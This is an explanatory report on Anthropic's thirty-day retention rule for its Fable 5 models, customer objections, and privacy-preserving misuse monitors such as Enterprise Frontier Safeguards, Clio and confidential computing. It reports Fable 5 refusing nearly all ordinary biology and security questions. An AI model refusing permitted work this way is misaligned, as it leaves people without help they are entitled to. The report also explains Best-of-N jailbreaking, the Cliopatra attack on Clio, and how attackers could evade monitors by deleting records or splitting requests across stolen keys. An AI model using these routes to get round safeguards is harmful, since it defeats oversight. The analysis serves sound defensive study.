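| Free, Pro and Max subscribers | Nothing |
| Businesses using Claude's chat app | Nothing |
| API customers with ZDR | Turn on retention for the workspaces that use the new models; other workspaces keep ZDR |
| ZDR customers on Amazon's or Google's cloud | Turn on retention there; the records stay with the cloud company |
| ZDR customers on Microsoft's cloud | Set up a separate subscription |

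By default, only automated systems process the records. A few approved reviewers can open flagged conversations, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Eligible organisations can also hold the encryption keys themselves. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Anthropic promised not to train new models on the text or use it for anything except safety.

Anthropic automatically deletes the text after thirty days, with some exceptions. At launch, the exceptions were safety investigations and legal duties. By July, the written policy also let Anthropic keep anything an automated system had flagged, including false alarms. The July version let reviewers access the text for any potential harm, rather than only *serious* harm, and no longer mentioned software that stopped them from copying or exporting it. These changes in wording may not have changed what Anthropic's staff do.

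Trade reporters soon wrote that flagged text could be kept for up to two years. *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) presents this figure as part of the new policy, but it comes from Anthropic's existing general policy on flagged content. The page on Covered Models gives no upper limit. The June rule made the two-year period apply to customers who had previously left no records to flag and keep.

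### Why Anthropic wanted the records

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on its filters by its own staff, government testers and outside firms. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to help with a very broad range of forbidden requests, but the company thinks somebody probably will. It plans to make jailbreaks narrow or hard to find, and to watch closely enough to shut down the ones that succeed. It can't study how an attacker got through if it has already discarded the prompt.

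Best-of-N jailbreaking shows the limits of checking each request separately. An attacker takes a prompt that the model refuses and sends hundreds of slight variations. Suppose each has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the rest. With 300 variations, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. A per-request check would block about 297 of them and miss about three. Anyone reading all 300 together would recognize the attack immediately and could use the successful variations to repair the filter.

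This is a good reason to keep text, but not for thirty days. A program can send 300 prompts in minutes, so a day's records would catch most such attempts. The case for keeping a month of records depends on slower attacks. Anthropic names state espionage and data extortion, in which individual requests can look harmless for weeks.

A business whose keys are stolen has its own reason to want records, because it is the victim. Anthropic says it caught several attacks of this kind only by looking across many requests. The blogger at ai.rud.is, who reads the August risk report as a security practitioner, finds this argument more grounded than the one about campaigns. Organizations ordinarily keep security logs for the same reason. Customers with zero retention may not have considered that it also covers anyone who steals their key, so Anthropic discards the thief's prompts along with the owner's.

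Anthropic also wanted the records to reduce false alarms in its filters, which were a problem at launch. The testing firm Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. When Vals counted refusals as wrong answers, the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from about 93% to 56%.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, which predicted that the decision to require records would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". The same passage called retention "essential" for catching attacks spread over many requests. Companies rarely risk sales for a rule they think is pointless, so Anthropic very likely believed this argument, whether or not it was right.

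### What customers objected to

Some of the anger was about contracts. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reported that using one of the new models would void a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no way to opt out. The change was less severe than this suggests, because customers had to turn retention on themselves and older Claude models kept the old terms. But the rule also covers future models, so a company that insisted on zero retention would have been stuck with ageing models while its competitors moved to newer ones.

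Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, explains why many customers were also not free to agree to the requirement. When a company adds another firm that stores its data, it may have to notify all of its own customers and update its contracts with them. Some information, such as privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, comes with rules about who may see it. A bank's or law firm's own staff have the training and clearance to read this information, but Anthropic's reviewers do not.

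Stored text can also be stolen. In *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a thread lebovic started on the programming forum Hacker News, one commenter pointed out that "all traffic" from a coding agent amounts to the whole codebase it works on. A thief who broke into the store would get a month of such traffic from every customer.

Anthropic says its protections against theft of its models are meant to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. It says no leading AI developer meets the higher standard of stopping those too. These statements don't concern customer records, though it would be surprising if an AI company guarded prompts better than its own models. Deleting records after thirty days limits how much a thief can take in one break-in. It helps less with passwords and keys in those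 records, which may still work on day thirty.

A court can also demand stored text. When a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve its users' deleted chats in 2025, the order did not affect ZDR customers because OpenAI stored nothing of theirs. Under the June rule, Anthropic would have held a month of prompts from its own ZDR customers.

Finally, customers didn't know what would get their prompts flagged. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a newsletter article, objects that neither company has disclosed its criteria for calling something a cyberattack or unsafe, and that customers can't tell when Anthropic might change its definition. Anthropic says flagged cases are rare. But if the systems that flag text for review are nearly as sensitive as the filters were at launch, a drug company could have a good share of its ordinary research kept for two years and opened to reviewers.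 Publishing detailed criteria would help attackers avoid them, which is a fair reason for some secrecy, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't publish how often it flags business customers and how often those flags are wrong.

### Who stayed away

Microsoft reacted within a day. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that the company was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms, over concerns about customer data and confidential information. According to Free Press Journal, the internal versions of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, did not offer Fable 5 but kept other Claude models because they ran under zero data retention (ZDR). Microsoft was selling Fable 5 to customers through its own cloud at the time.

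The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of reasoning tests for AI, refused for a different reason. It has to send its unpublished questions to each model it tests, and a test is worthless if its questions leak, so the foundation requires a zero-retention agreement from every provider. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5, and said it would publish results if it could get them without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private questions.

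Not everyone objected. Vals AI, which uses private tests as well as public ones, still published scores. A copy of Anthropic's launch-day page in the same Hacker News discussion includes endorsements from the security chiefs of the software company Databricks and the payments company Stripe, which Anthropic presumably chose because they were favourable. By September, Stripe was also praising the replacement, which lets the company keep the logs in its own cloud account.

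The number of customers who refused is unclear. The newsletter comparison says that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 but gives no number, and Anthropic says only that many found retention difficult.

### Three days on sale

Sales figures would not settle the question either, because a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 almost immediately. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for any foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone.

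Anthropic understood that the government had issued the order, which was unrelated to data retention, after learning of a way to bypass Fable 5's filters. The company had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and it called the recall a misunderstanding. Lutkus reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with the thirty-day rule unchanged.

A company that avoided Fable 5 that summer could therefore have been worried about its records, annoyed by the refusals or afraid of another shutdown. Ashish Nagar, who runs the customer service software company LevelAI, told Willing that businesses should not depend on a public AI provider for anything critical because "this stuff can be cut off anytime". The objections from Microsoft and the ARC Prize Foundation are better evidence about the rule than any sales figure, because both were specifically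 about retention.

AI companies could also vet their customers instead of keeping records. Geoffrey Mattson, who runs the identity security firm SecureAuth, argued in the same article that the shutdown had to cover everyone because Anthropic didn't know who was using the model. He expects AI companies to start checking customers' identities and intentions, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. That would make it harder to open a fraudulent account, but it wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen key, because the provider would have vetted the key's owner and not the thief.

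### The threat report and the missing cases

In its September threat report, Anthropic says that only one of the misuse cases, an instance of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is the best public evidence on how people misused these models after launch, but it may not show whether the thirty-day rule was justified.

The exception appears to be Zhipu, a Chinese AI company known abroad as Z.ai. Its researchers tried to copy Fable's hacking skills by training a model on Fable's answers. Fable's filters got in the way, and the researchers eventually gave up. Anthropic watched them switch to its older Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

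So the filters seem to have worked, at least against Zhipu. That is little evidence for the thirty-day rule, because the filters check each request as it comes in and would have hindered Zhipu just as much if Anthropic had deleted every prompt a second later.

The other cases suggest that Anthropic could catch a lot of misuse without the rule, since it caught roughly forty operations on models that the rule never covered. Most accounts don't have ZDR, so Anthropic already held records of what many attackers did. The rule could add evidence only when an attacker used a ZDR customer's account. Anthropic grants ZDR only to businesses it considers eligible, so an outside attacker would usually need a stolen key to use one of those accounts.

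Nobody outside Anthropic knows how often this happens. The report describes several campaigns that used keys stolen from Anthropic's business customers, but it doesn't say whether any of those customers had ZDR. If any did, Anthropic would have had no prompts from them to investigate, so the attacks the rule is meant to catch are the most likely to be missing from the report.

Timing may explain part of the result. Fable 5 was on sale for about 65 days of the nine months the report covers. Some attackers on older models worked for three weeks or a month, so Anthropic might not have detected a campaign that began on Fable 5 in August by the time it finished writing.

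Anthropic may also have missed cases. Its biological filters failed on contractor traffic for eleven months without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is reports that, for a few days after Fable 5 launched, a bug on one platform weakened a defence that rewrites parts of the model's output to make them less useful for distillation. The August risk report calls these defences "not yet highly robust".

The Zhipu case makes it fairly likely that the filters deterred some people. What Anthropic has published doesn't show whether the rule was unnecessary or attackers went undetected. Anthropic could help by reporting how many flags came from customers who had zero data retention (ZDR) before June, and how many of those flags its reviewers confirmed. A few confirmed cases of stolen keys would strongly support the rule.

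### OpenAI refuses, and Anthropic changes course

Anthropic's worry that competitors would not follow came true on 19 August, five days after it published the risk report, when OpenAI announced that eligible API customers would keep ZDR on its most capable models. Without naming Anthropic, OpenAI wrote that some recent releases had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' security obligations or their promises to the people they serve.

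OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger, however. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. OpenAI responded by previewing Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find such patterns without letting OpenAI staff read the text. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since Anthropic, its main rival, had just predicted in writing that it would lose customers over the issue.

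News that Anthropic would soften its rule came out the next day. The Stack reports that Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that the company had been working with more than 100 customers on a system that would keep the data on infrastructure the customers controlled. Consultations on that scale must have started before OpenAI's post, so customer pressure probably explains the change better than the post does, though the post may have affected the timing. Douglas also wrote that unusual activity is much easier to detect "over hours or days of behaviour". That supports keeping records, but it is a much shorter period than thirty days.

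On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers hold the records themselves while Anthropic's automated systems search them for misuse. Anthropic had discussed the design with a quarter of the hundred largest US companies and with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, as The Stack pointed out, so CX Today was only partly right to describe the change as dropping the retention requirement. Fable 5.1 also remains a Covered Model, according to AWS (2026).

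The system wasn't ready, and Anthropic planned to roll it out in phases, starting later in the autumn. In the meantime, it gave eligible customers full ZDR on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. This let some of its largest customers use its best public model without any records, less than three weeks after Anthropic had called records essential. Anthropic was also relaxing its filters. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests by mistake, partly because users may now ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write attacks that exploit them.

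Thieves want established banks' keys more than most, so Anthropic's argument about stolen keys applied especially to those banks. Anthropic could reasonably argue that such banks are unlikely to attack anyone and have their own security teams. It evidently decided to accept the risk for a few months. This doesn't prove that the records were useless, but "essential" was too strong a word.

Smaller customers were less likely to be exempt. As of October, Anthropic still required thirty days of storage from any ZDR organisation that had not been notified that it was eligible for the exception.

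## Can misuse be found in records the provider cannot read?

Anthropic let its largest customers use Fable 5 without any records as a stopgap while it was building a monitor. The monitor was meant to detect a campaign spread over weeks without letting anyone at the company read the prompts. OpenAI had promised something similar two weeks earlier.

"Cannot read" can mean several things. A provider can keep the records but show its staff only summaries of what large groups of users do. It can leave the records in the customer's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys, and search them there with software. It can also process prompts on hardware that its engineers can't inspect.

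### Clio, which shows groups and hides people

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their chats (Tamkin, McCain et al., *Clio*, 2024). In one such chat, a woman in Leeds might ask Claude to help her write to her landlord about mould that is making her son's asthma worse.

Clio has a model read a woman's chat and note a few features, such as the language, the number of turns and the general request, perhaps "help writing a complaint to a landlord". The model is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details. A program turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the ones with close numbers. A model then gives each group a title and a short description. Clio drops any group with too few accounts or chats, and another model checks the remaining descriptions for private details.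 Anthropic's staff see a tree of topics with the size of each, and the woman's chat is counted under "housing disputes".

On 19,476 invented chats whose topics the researchers knew, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio can also reveal misuse that no single chat shows. In September 2024, it found a network of automated accounts writing spam to push websites up search rankings. None of the chats broke Anthropic's rules alone, but the pattern across accounts did, and Anthropic removed the network. To do that, Anthropic's staff had to trace the group back to its accounts, using records that the company held and could read. Only a few authorised people are allowed to do this.

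Clio needs readable records from the start because a model reads each chat in full. Anthropic excluded some accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR). Clio therefore could not have detected a thief using one of those organisations' keys.

### What a summary can give away

A summary can leak private details even after names are removed. *Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on Clio by someone who can see its output. The attacker submits invented chats designed to be grouped with the victim's. The attacker's accounts help the group reach the minimum size, and the victim's details can then end up in the group's description. In tests on made-up medical chats, an attacker who knew a person's basic demographics and one symptom recovered that person's medical history in 39% of cases. The model that checks for private details missed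 major leaks. Ordinary users can't browse Clio's output, so the risk comes mostly from insiders and from what Anthropic publishes.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what a published result can reveal about one person. A method meets the limit if it is almost equally likely to produce any given result whether or not the woman's chat is in the collection, with all the other chats unchanged. The two probabilities may differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number that sets how strict the limit is. With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.72, so someone who thought there was a 50% chance that her chat was in the collection could be at most 73% sure after reading the result. Software usually meets the limit by adding random noise to its counts and dropping anything too rare to stand out from the noise.

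Google researchers applied this to chat summaries in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Their system adds noise when it groups chats and again when it counts the keywords in each group, then has a model write the summary from the surviving keywords alone. They also tried to tell from the summaries whether a particular sensitive chat was in the data. Their attack had an AUC of 0.53 against this system and 0.58 against a similar one without the noise, where 0.5 is guessing.

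The same limit explains why these summaries can't reliably stop a single attacker. Suppose a provider builds an alarm that uses only summaries with ε = 1 for each account, and it goes off by mistake on 1% of days. If an attacker opens one account, the alarm can go off on at most 2.7% of days, because his presence can't change the probability of any result by more than a factor of 2.72. Practical versions allow a tiny extra margin, which barely matters here. A better-designed alarm with the same false-alarm rate couldn't exceed this limit, because the attacker gets the same protection as every other user.

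This protection weakens as the attacker adds accounts. With five accounts, the factor is e^5, or about 148, and the limit no longer rules out a reliable alarm. A private summary might therefore reveal a spam network with hundreds of accounts, but it will not reveal a spy who uses only one.

### A stolen key under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

To stop a particular person, a monitor has to read that person's requests. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) reads requests in storage that belongs to the customer. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened EFS as a public beta on 23 November.

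Suppose the Frankfurt bank with the coding agent has signed up, and a thief has stolen its API key. The thief sends a request, and Anthropic's model answers it after the usual per-request checks. Anthropic's service then writes an encrypted record to the bank's own cloud storage and deletes its temporary copies. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which cites Anthropic's documentation.

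The bank has to keep these records for thirty days. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic software that does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. The software looks for patterns across requests, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and signs of stolen credentials. It can also detect an agent that goes beyond what its user intended.

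If the software finds something, it creates an alert called a Safety Case. Abdullahi says the alert lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but not their text. The bank's security staff can load it into the system they already use for other alerts. Anthropic gets an alert too, but can't open the data behind it. The bank's staff look at the transcripts, see that no employee sent them, cancel the key and report back to Anthropic.

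For a stolen key, this may work better than review by Anthropic's staff, who would have to guess which requests came from the bank's own programmers. The bank can ask its programmers, and it knows whether it hired someone to test its defences. It can therefore settle many ambiguous cases that Anthropic could not settle even with more records.

The bank's staff may have trouble finding the text, however. According to Exame, the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's own staff can't read directly, possibly because they contain the model's reasoning, which a rival could use to copy the model. So the bank presumably has to look up the flagged IDs in its own logs. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* already recommends that API customers store an ID with each request so that they can find the content later. A customer that keeps no logs of its own might get an alert but have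 no readable text to check.

### What holding the keys does

Customer-managed keys are encryption keys that the customer holds, and stored records can't be read without them. Software usually encrypts each record with a separate key, then encrypts that key with a master key kept in the customer's key service. To read a record, a program must first have the key service decrypt that record's key.

The customer can therefore refuse access and see who requested it. Anthropic says that when it encrypts data with a customer's key, the customer's cloud provider logs each operation. The bank could see that the monitor opened 4,000 records on Tuesday afternoon, but the log doesn't show what the monitor did with the text.

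The main weakness of leaving the records with the customer is that misuse is harder to find. The newsletter article *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes "our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it", because the company's own software has to unlock the data to scan it. The model also has to process every prompt to answer it, so the provider's servers handle the text at least once, however the customer stores it.

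Customer-held records still protect privacy. They prevent Anthropic's staff from opening flagged conversations, and a thief who breaks into Anthropic won't find a month of everyone's records in one place. Anthropic would also have fewer records for a court to demand, though according to the newsletter, neither company has said whether someone suing it could obtain logs held by its customers.

### Private Safety Processing compared

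OpenAI's Private Safety Processing has much the same aim. OpenAI says that for ZDR customers the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. It was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems look for patterns across related requests and send OpenAI a narrow signal.

| | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
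|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | The customer's cloud storage | The customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI's servers in the version under development |
| How long they stay | Thirty days | Not stated in OpenAI's announcement |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer |
| What the monitor reads | Prompts and answers, and possibly the model's reasoning, across requests | Prompts and answers across related requests |
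| What the provider receives | An alert and monitoring data, without the text | The category and severity of the activity, without the text |
| What the customer receives | A Safety Case with the type of harm and transcript IDs | The full alert |
| Who reviews the text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, who may choose to share it with OpenAI |
| Who or what is left out | Consumer accounts, ineligible businesses and, for now, Microsoft's cloud | Consumer ChatGPT accounts and ineligible businesses |

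In August, the two companies seemed further apart. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Anthropic has since largely adopted OpenAI's position for customers covered by EFS.

Gogia also observed that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. OpenAI does not say how long it keeps that information. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic hasn't said how far back the EFS monitor looks in each scan. If each scan covers only the last three days, storing logs for thirty days does little to help catch a slow attacker.

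Neither system covers ordinary subscribers. According to Exame, EFS doesn't automatically change the terms of personal Claude accounts, so a freelance programmer on a monthly plan has less privacy than a bank that uses EFS. Her agent's records may well contain strangers' messages too. OpenAI's exception for suspected child-abuse images still applies.

EFS also doesn't cover all the work agents do. Exame reports that on Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the main programming interface but doesn't automatically extend to uploaded files, batch job results or sessions of Claude Managed Agents, the hosted service whose memory stores keep old versions of deleted notes. A company that doesn't want Anthropic to hold its agents' notes would have to run the agents and store the notes itself.

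### Confidential computing

Under either system, customers have to take the provider's word for what the monitor does when it reads their records. Confidential computing could let them check some of this. It runs a program inside a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator can't look into. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with this feature.

The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with a key that never leaves the chip. If an engineer with full control of the server copies that memory, she gets meaningless data. The bank can't inspect the server in person to confirm this setup, so remote attestation provides the evidence in four steps.

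1. When the program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. The chip signs the fingerprint with a secret key that its manufacturer installed.
3. The bank's computer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public records, and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.
4. If both match, the bank sends its data over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected part of the chip.

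A monitor could run the same way. The bank's key service would release the key to the bank's records only to a program with an approved fingerprint. The bank would then know which program had read its records, and an engineer at Anthropic could not secretly replace that program with one that copied the records. Anthropic's September announcement of EFS doesn't mention attestation, and the protection it describes depends on who holds the storage and the keys.

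OpenAI has gone further with a separate product, Private Inference, which aims to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot with a small group of customers on 25 November. An OpenAI job advertisement, *Software Engineer, Private Computing*, says the team aims to keep users' data private "even from OpenAI".

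*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, says that Apple, Google and Meta already run systems of this kind in production. It warns that these systems don't give the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, because users still have to trust the hardware manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse monitoring, among others.

### What the hardware cannot prove

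The chip's maker has to keep its signing keys safe, since anyone who had one could fake an attestation. Someone with physical access to a server may also be able to steal keys. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts the keys that sign attestations by attaching equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory. Chip makers generally don't claim to protect against attacks like this. Someone attacking over the internet can't do it, but the provider or cloud company that owns the building could, and the customer wanted protection from them too.

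The fingerprint also shows only which program is running, not what it does, so someone has to check the program itself. Apple publishes the software that runs on its private AI servers so that researchers can inspect it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes a project to develop such software in the open. Publishing a misuse monitor is harder, because attackers could practise against a copy until they found requests it missed. A provider could instead show the monitor to an outside auditor, who would publish the fingerprint of the version that passed.

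The monitor's alerts can also leak data. If each alert gives one of 16 categories and one of four severity levels, there are 64 possible alerts, so each can carry six bits of information. A monitor rigged to leak a 100-bit password would need at least 17 alerts, which the customer might notice. A single alert would be enough if it could include a paragraph of free text. OpenAI's narrow signal is therefore a stronger protection than a promise that staff will not read the alerts for private details, provided that the format allows nothing else.

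Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that works on this, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk at the computing association USENIX, that such hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access. The talk's abstract also lists problems with these designs, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Each update gives the program a new fingerprint, so someone has to approve it again. If attackers find a way round the monitor, the provider will want to change it within hours, but the customer's approval may take weeks. The provider's engineers also can't look at what went wrong during an incident.

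### When the customer is the attacker

Alerting the customer is useful if the customer is the victim, but if the customer is the attacker, he learns that the provider suspects him and will report that nothing is wrong.

Anthropic still gets its own alert, and OpenAI can decide from the signal alone whether to enforce its rules. Either company could close the account without reading the records, but its staff couldn't check the automated judgement behind that decision.

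Both companies reduce the risk by choosing which customers get access. Anthropic checks whether an organisation is eligible, and submitting the EFS request form doesn't guarantee access. The Iranian malware developer with 16 one-person organisations would probably have failed that check. The Russian operation with a front research centre and real employees would have had a better chance of passing. The dating app studio was a real business, and its own managers would have reviewed any alerts about it. It might not have received any, since the harms Anthropic names for EFS are mostly cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen credentials.

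A dishonest employee at an honest company is easier to catch, provided he does not work in the team that reads the alerts.

Confidential computing does not change any of this. It hides an attacker's prompts from the provider's staff as well as it hides the bank's, so the staff see only what the monitor inside reports. Summaries of groups are even less useful for detecting misuse by one customer, because protecting each customer's privacy means limiting how much that customer's records can affect the summary. Differential privacy sets that limit mathematically.

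### One attacker with several customers' keys

The French-speaking hacker who attacked European parties spread his requests across several stolen keys. If four of the keys' owners had used EFS, each would have held a quarter of his requests in separate storage under a separate key, and a monitor would have searched each store separately.

In the earlier invented example, twenty weakly suspicious requests together gave a 91% probability that an account was hostile, but five gave only 0.03%. None of the four monitors would have had enough evidence to raise an alert, and without an alert, nothing would have left the four stores for Anthropic to connect. Anthropic says that EFS allows monitoring across time and accounts. That is plausible within one company, but it is hard to see how it works between companies whose records stay apart.

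The monitors could send out weaker evidence, such as a suspicion score for every session, which the provider could add up. But Anthropic would then be collecting scores on thousands of innocent sessions, and the combined scores are useful only if something else shows that they belong to the same person. Customers can pass Anthropic scrambled user IDs, which helps it follow one user within a customer's product, but a thief who has the customer's key will not send a real ID.

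A better link would be a detail that the attacker repeats, such as the address of a server he controls or his list of targets. Each monitor could scramble these details into fingerprints and send only the fingerprints. Two matching fingerprints would link two customers. However, anyone with the fingerprints could test guesses against them. A computer could scramble all ten billion or so ten-digit phone numbers in minutes and see which ones match.

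Protected hardware could solve this. One attested program could receive fingerprints from many customers, compare them using a secret that never leaves the chip, and report only the matches. The program could also read several customers' records together if they all agreed to release their keys to it. Neither company has announced anything like this. Customers might not accept it, since Anthropic's contract generally bars Anthropic from combining one customer's personal data with another's.

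Clio found a network that spanned many accounts, because it read all of the accounts' chats in one place. Separating customers' records removes that advantage.

### When the customer deletes the records

Whoever owns the storage can delete the records, and whoever holds the encryption keys can make them unreadable by disabling the keys. Reports differ on how much freedom customers have to do this. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* said in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies, while Metz reported in November that they must keep it for thirty days.

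The timing of a deletion matters more than the deletion itself. If the monitor has already scanned a record and raised an alert, deleting the record hampers the investigation but leaves the alert in place. A patient attacker who controls the storage would delete records every evening, so the monitor could never read more than a day's requests together.

Anthropic bills for every request, so it knows roughly how many records the store should hold. It should therefore be able to notice missing records, and could suspend a customer whose count doesn't match. Cloud companies also offer storage that blocks deletion until a set date. Either measure would prevent quiet deletion without giving Anthropic access to the text.

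Honest customers also need to delete records. Suppose a customer of the Frankfurt bank asks it to erase her data, and some of the stored records mention her. The bank's staff can't read the records directly, so they may not be able to find the right ones. They could delete the whole store, which would leave the monitor without the records it needs, or wait until the thirty days run out. The bank has a month to respond, so waiting would often be practical, but the format makes it hard for the bank to show that it has erased her data.

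### Alerts the provider cannot check

Under the June rule, an Anthropic reviewer could open a flagged conversation and see that it was a false alarm. Now only the customer can do that. Suppose 1,000 businesses use EFS and one is hostile. If the monitor flags that one and wrongly flags 1% of the others, Anthropic gets about eleven alerts. All eleven customers say their alert was a false alarm, and ten are telling the truth. Anthropic can cut off all eleven, trust all eleven, or ask for proof.

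OpenAI lets customers share the relevant text to appeal or explain. This helps an honest software company, but the customers with the strongest reasons for using the system are the least able to defend themselves this way. A law firm, for example, may be unable to share a client's documents, so OpenAI could infer little from its refusal about whether it had done anything wrong.

The provider also loses the chance to learn from the monitor's mistakes. Anthropic originally wanted records partly to study how attackers got past its filters and to reduce false alarms. Exame reports that Anthropic doesn't use the EFS data to train its models or its classifiers. If a customer reports only that an alert was wrong, Anthropic doesn't learn why. After a year, the monitor could be noticeably worse than one that Anthropic's staff can correct.

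An honest customer can test the monitor in a way that Anthropic can't on real traffic. The bank could hire people to run a fake attack on its own account over three weeks and see whether an alert arrives. If several banks did this and published the results, outsiders would have their first measurement of how many slow attacks such a system misses. Each customer would have to pay for its own test and for staff to read the alerts afterwards.

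### What is running, and who has checked it

| System | State in early December 2026 | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Clio | In use at Anthropic since 2024 | Researchers attacked it using invented chats |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Public beta since 23 November | Customers tried it before the beta; no published audit has come to light |
| Private Safety Processing | Rollout began in September | Early customers tested it; no published audit has come to light |
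| Private Inference | Small pilot since 25 November | None, since OpenAI has not disclosed the technical design |

Darth Sahara reports that OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in September, as planned. OpenAI had also promised a technical white paper that month, but there is no sign that it has published one. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out in August that until the paper appears, nobody outside OpenAI can check its central claim, that the system finds patterns across requests without anyone at the company reading them. Early customers included Microsoft and Databricks, but a customer can check only its own side of the system.

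IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese report on the pilot of Private Inference, says OpenAI had not disclosed which customers were testing it, its launch date or its price. It quotes Shekar, the OpenAI employee handling requests to join the pilot, as saying the company is acquiring confidential computing capacity so that it can expand.

Anthropic has released more detail, and its customers have had more say. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried EFS before the public beta, and eight members of a security group for large US financial firms helped define who would hold the data and the keys, and when, if ever, a person could look at the data. These firms know their own regulators' demands well, but they are prospective customers, not independent auditors, and they were mostly negotiating over who would see their data. Victims of attacks, who would want to know how many campaigns the monitor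 misses, were not part of those talks.

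## What happens after an agent's activity is flagged?

Unless the customer reviews its own flags, someone at the provider decides how to handle each one. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes this process for ChatGPT. A trained reviewer reads the flagged conversation in context and considers the user's behavior over time, then dismisses the flag, finds a violation or escalates the case. If a violation warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off the user's access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. A few cases go to a deeper investigation, in which staff decide whether to call the police.

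Some penalties stop short of a ban. *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes rules under which a user who asks for sexual material involving children sees a warning that points to support services and loses access to their account for 24 hours. Repeat offenders lose access permanently. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026), OpenAI has also said that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone fixates on violence, and that several such endings may lead to a paused account.

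A ban does less against a hacker who runs agents, because he keeps his files and can continue from another account. Warning other people may help more. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies, where appropriate, after each hacking operation in its September report. It also published technical traces, such as malware names, which defenders can look for on their own systems without seeing anything a customer wrote.

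A victim who is warned can immediately cancel a key or change a password. But the provider may know the victim only as a name in an agent's output. Anthropic managed to reach only two of the three organisations affected by the break-ins it disclosed in July.

### Bans, appeals and reversals

| Published count | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | None on its transparency page |
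| Appeals, same period | 398,000 | None on its transparency page |
| Bans reversed on appeal, same period | 42,000 | None on its transparency page |
| Child-abuse reports to the US clearinghouse, same period | 15,079 | 126,597 |
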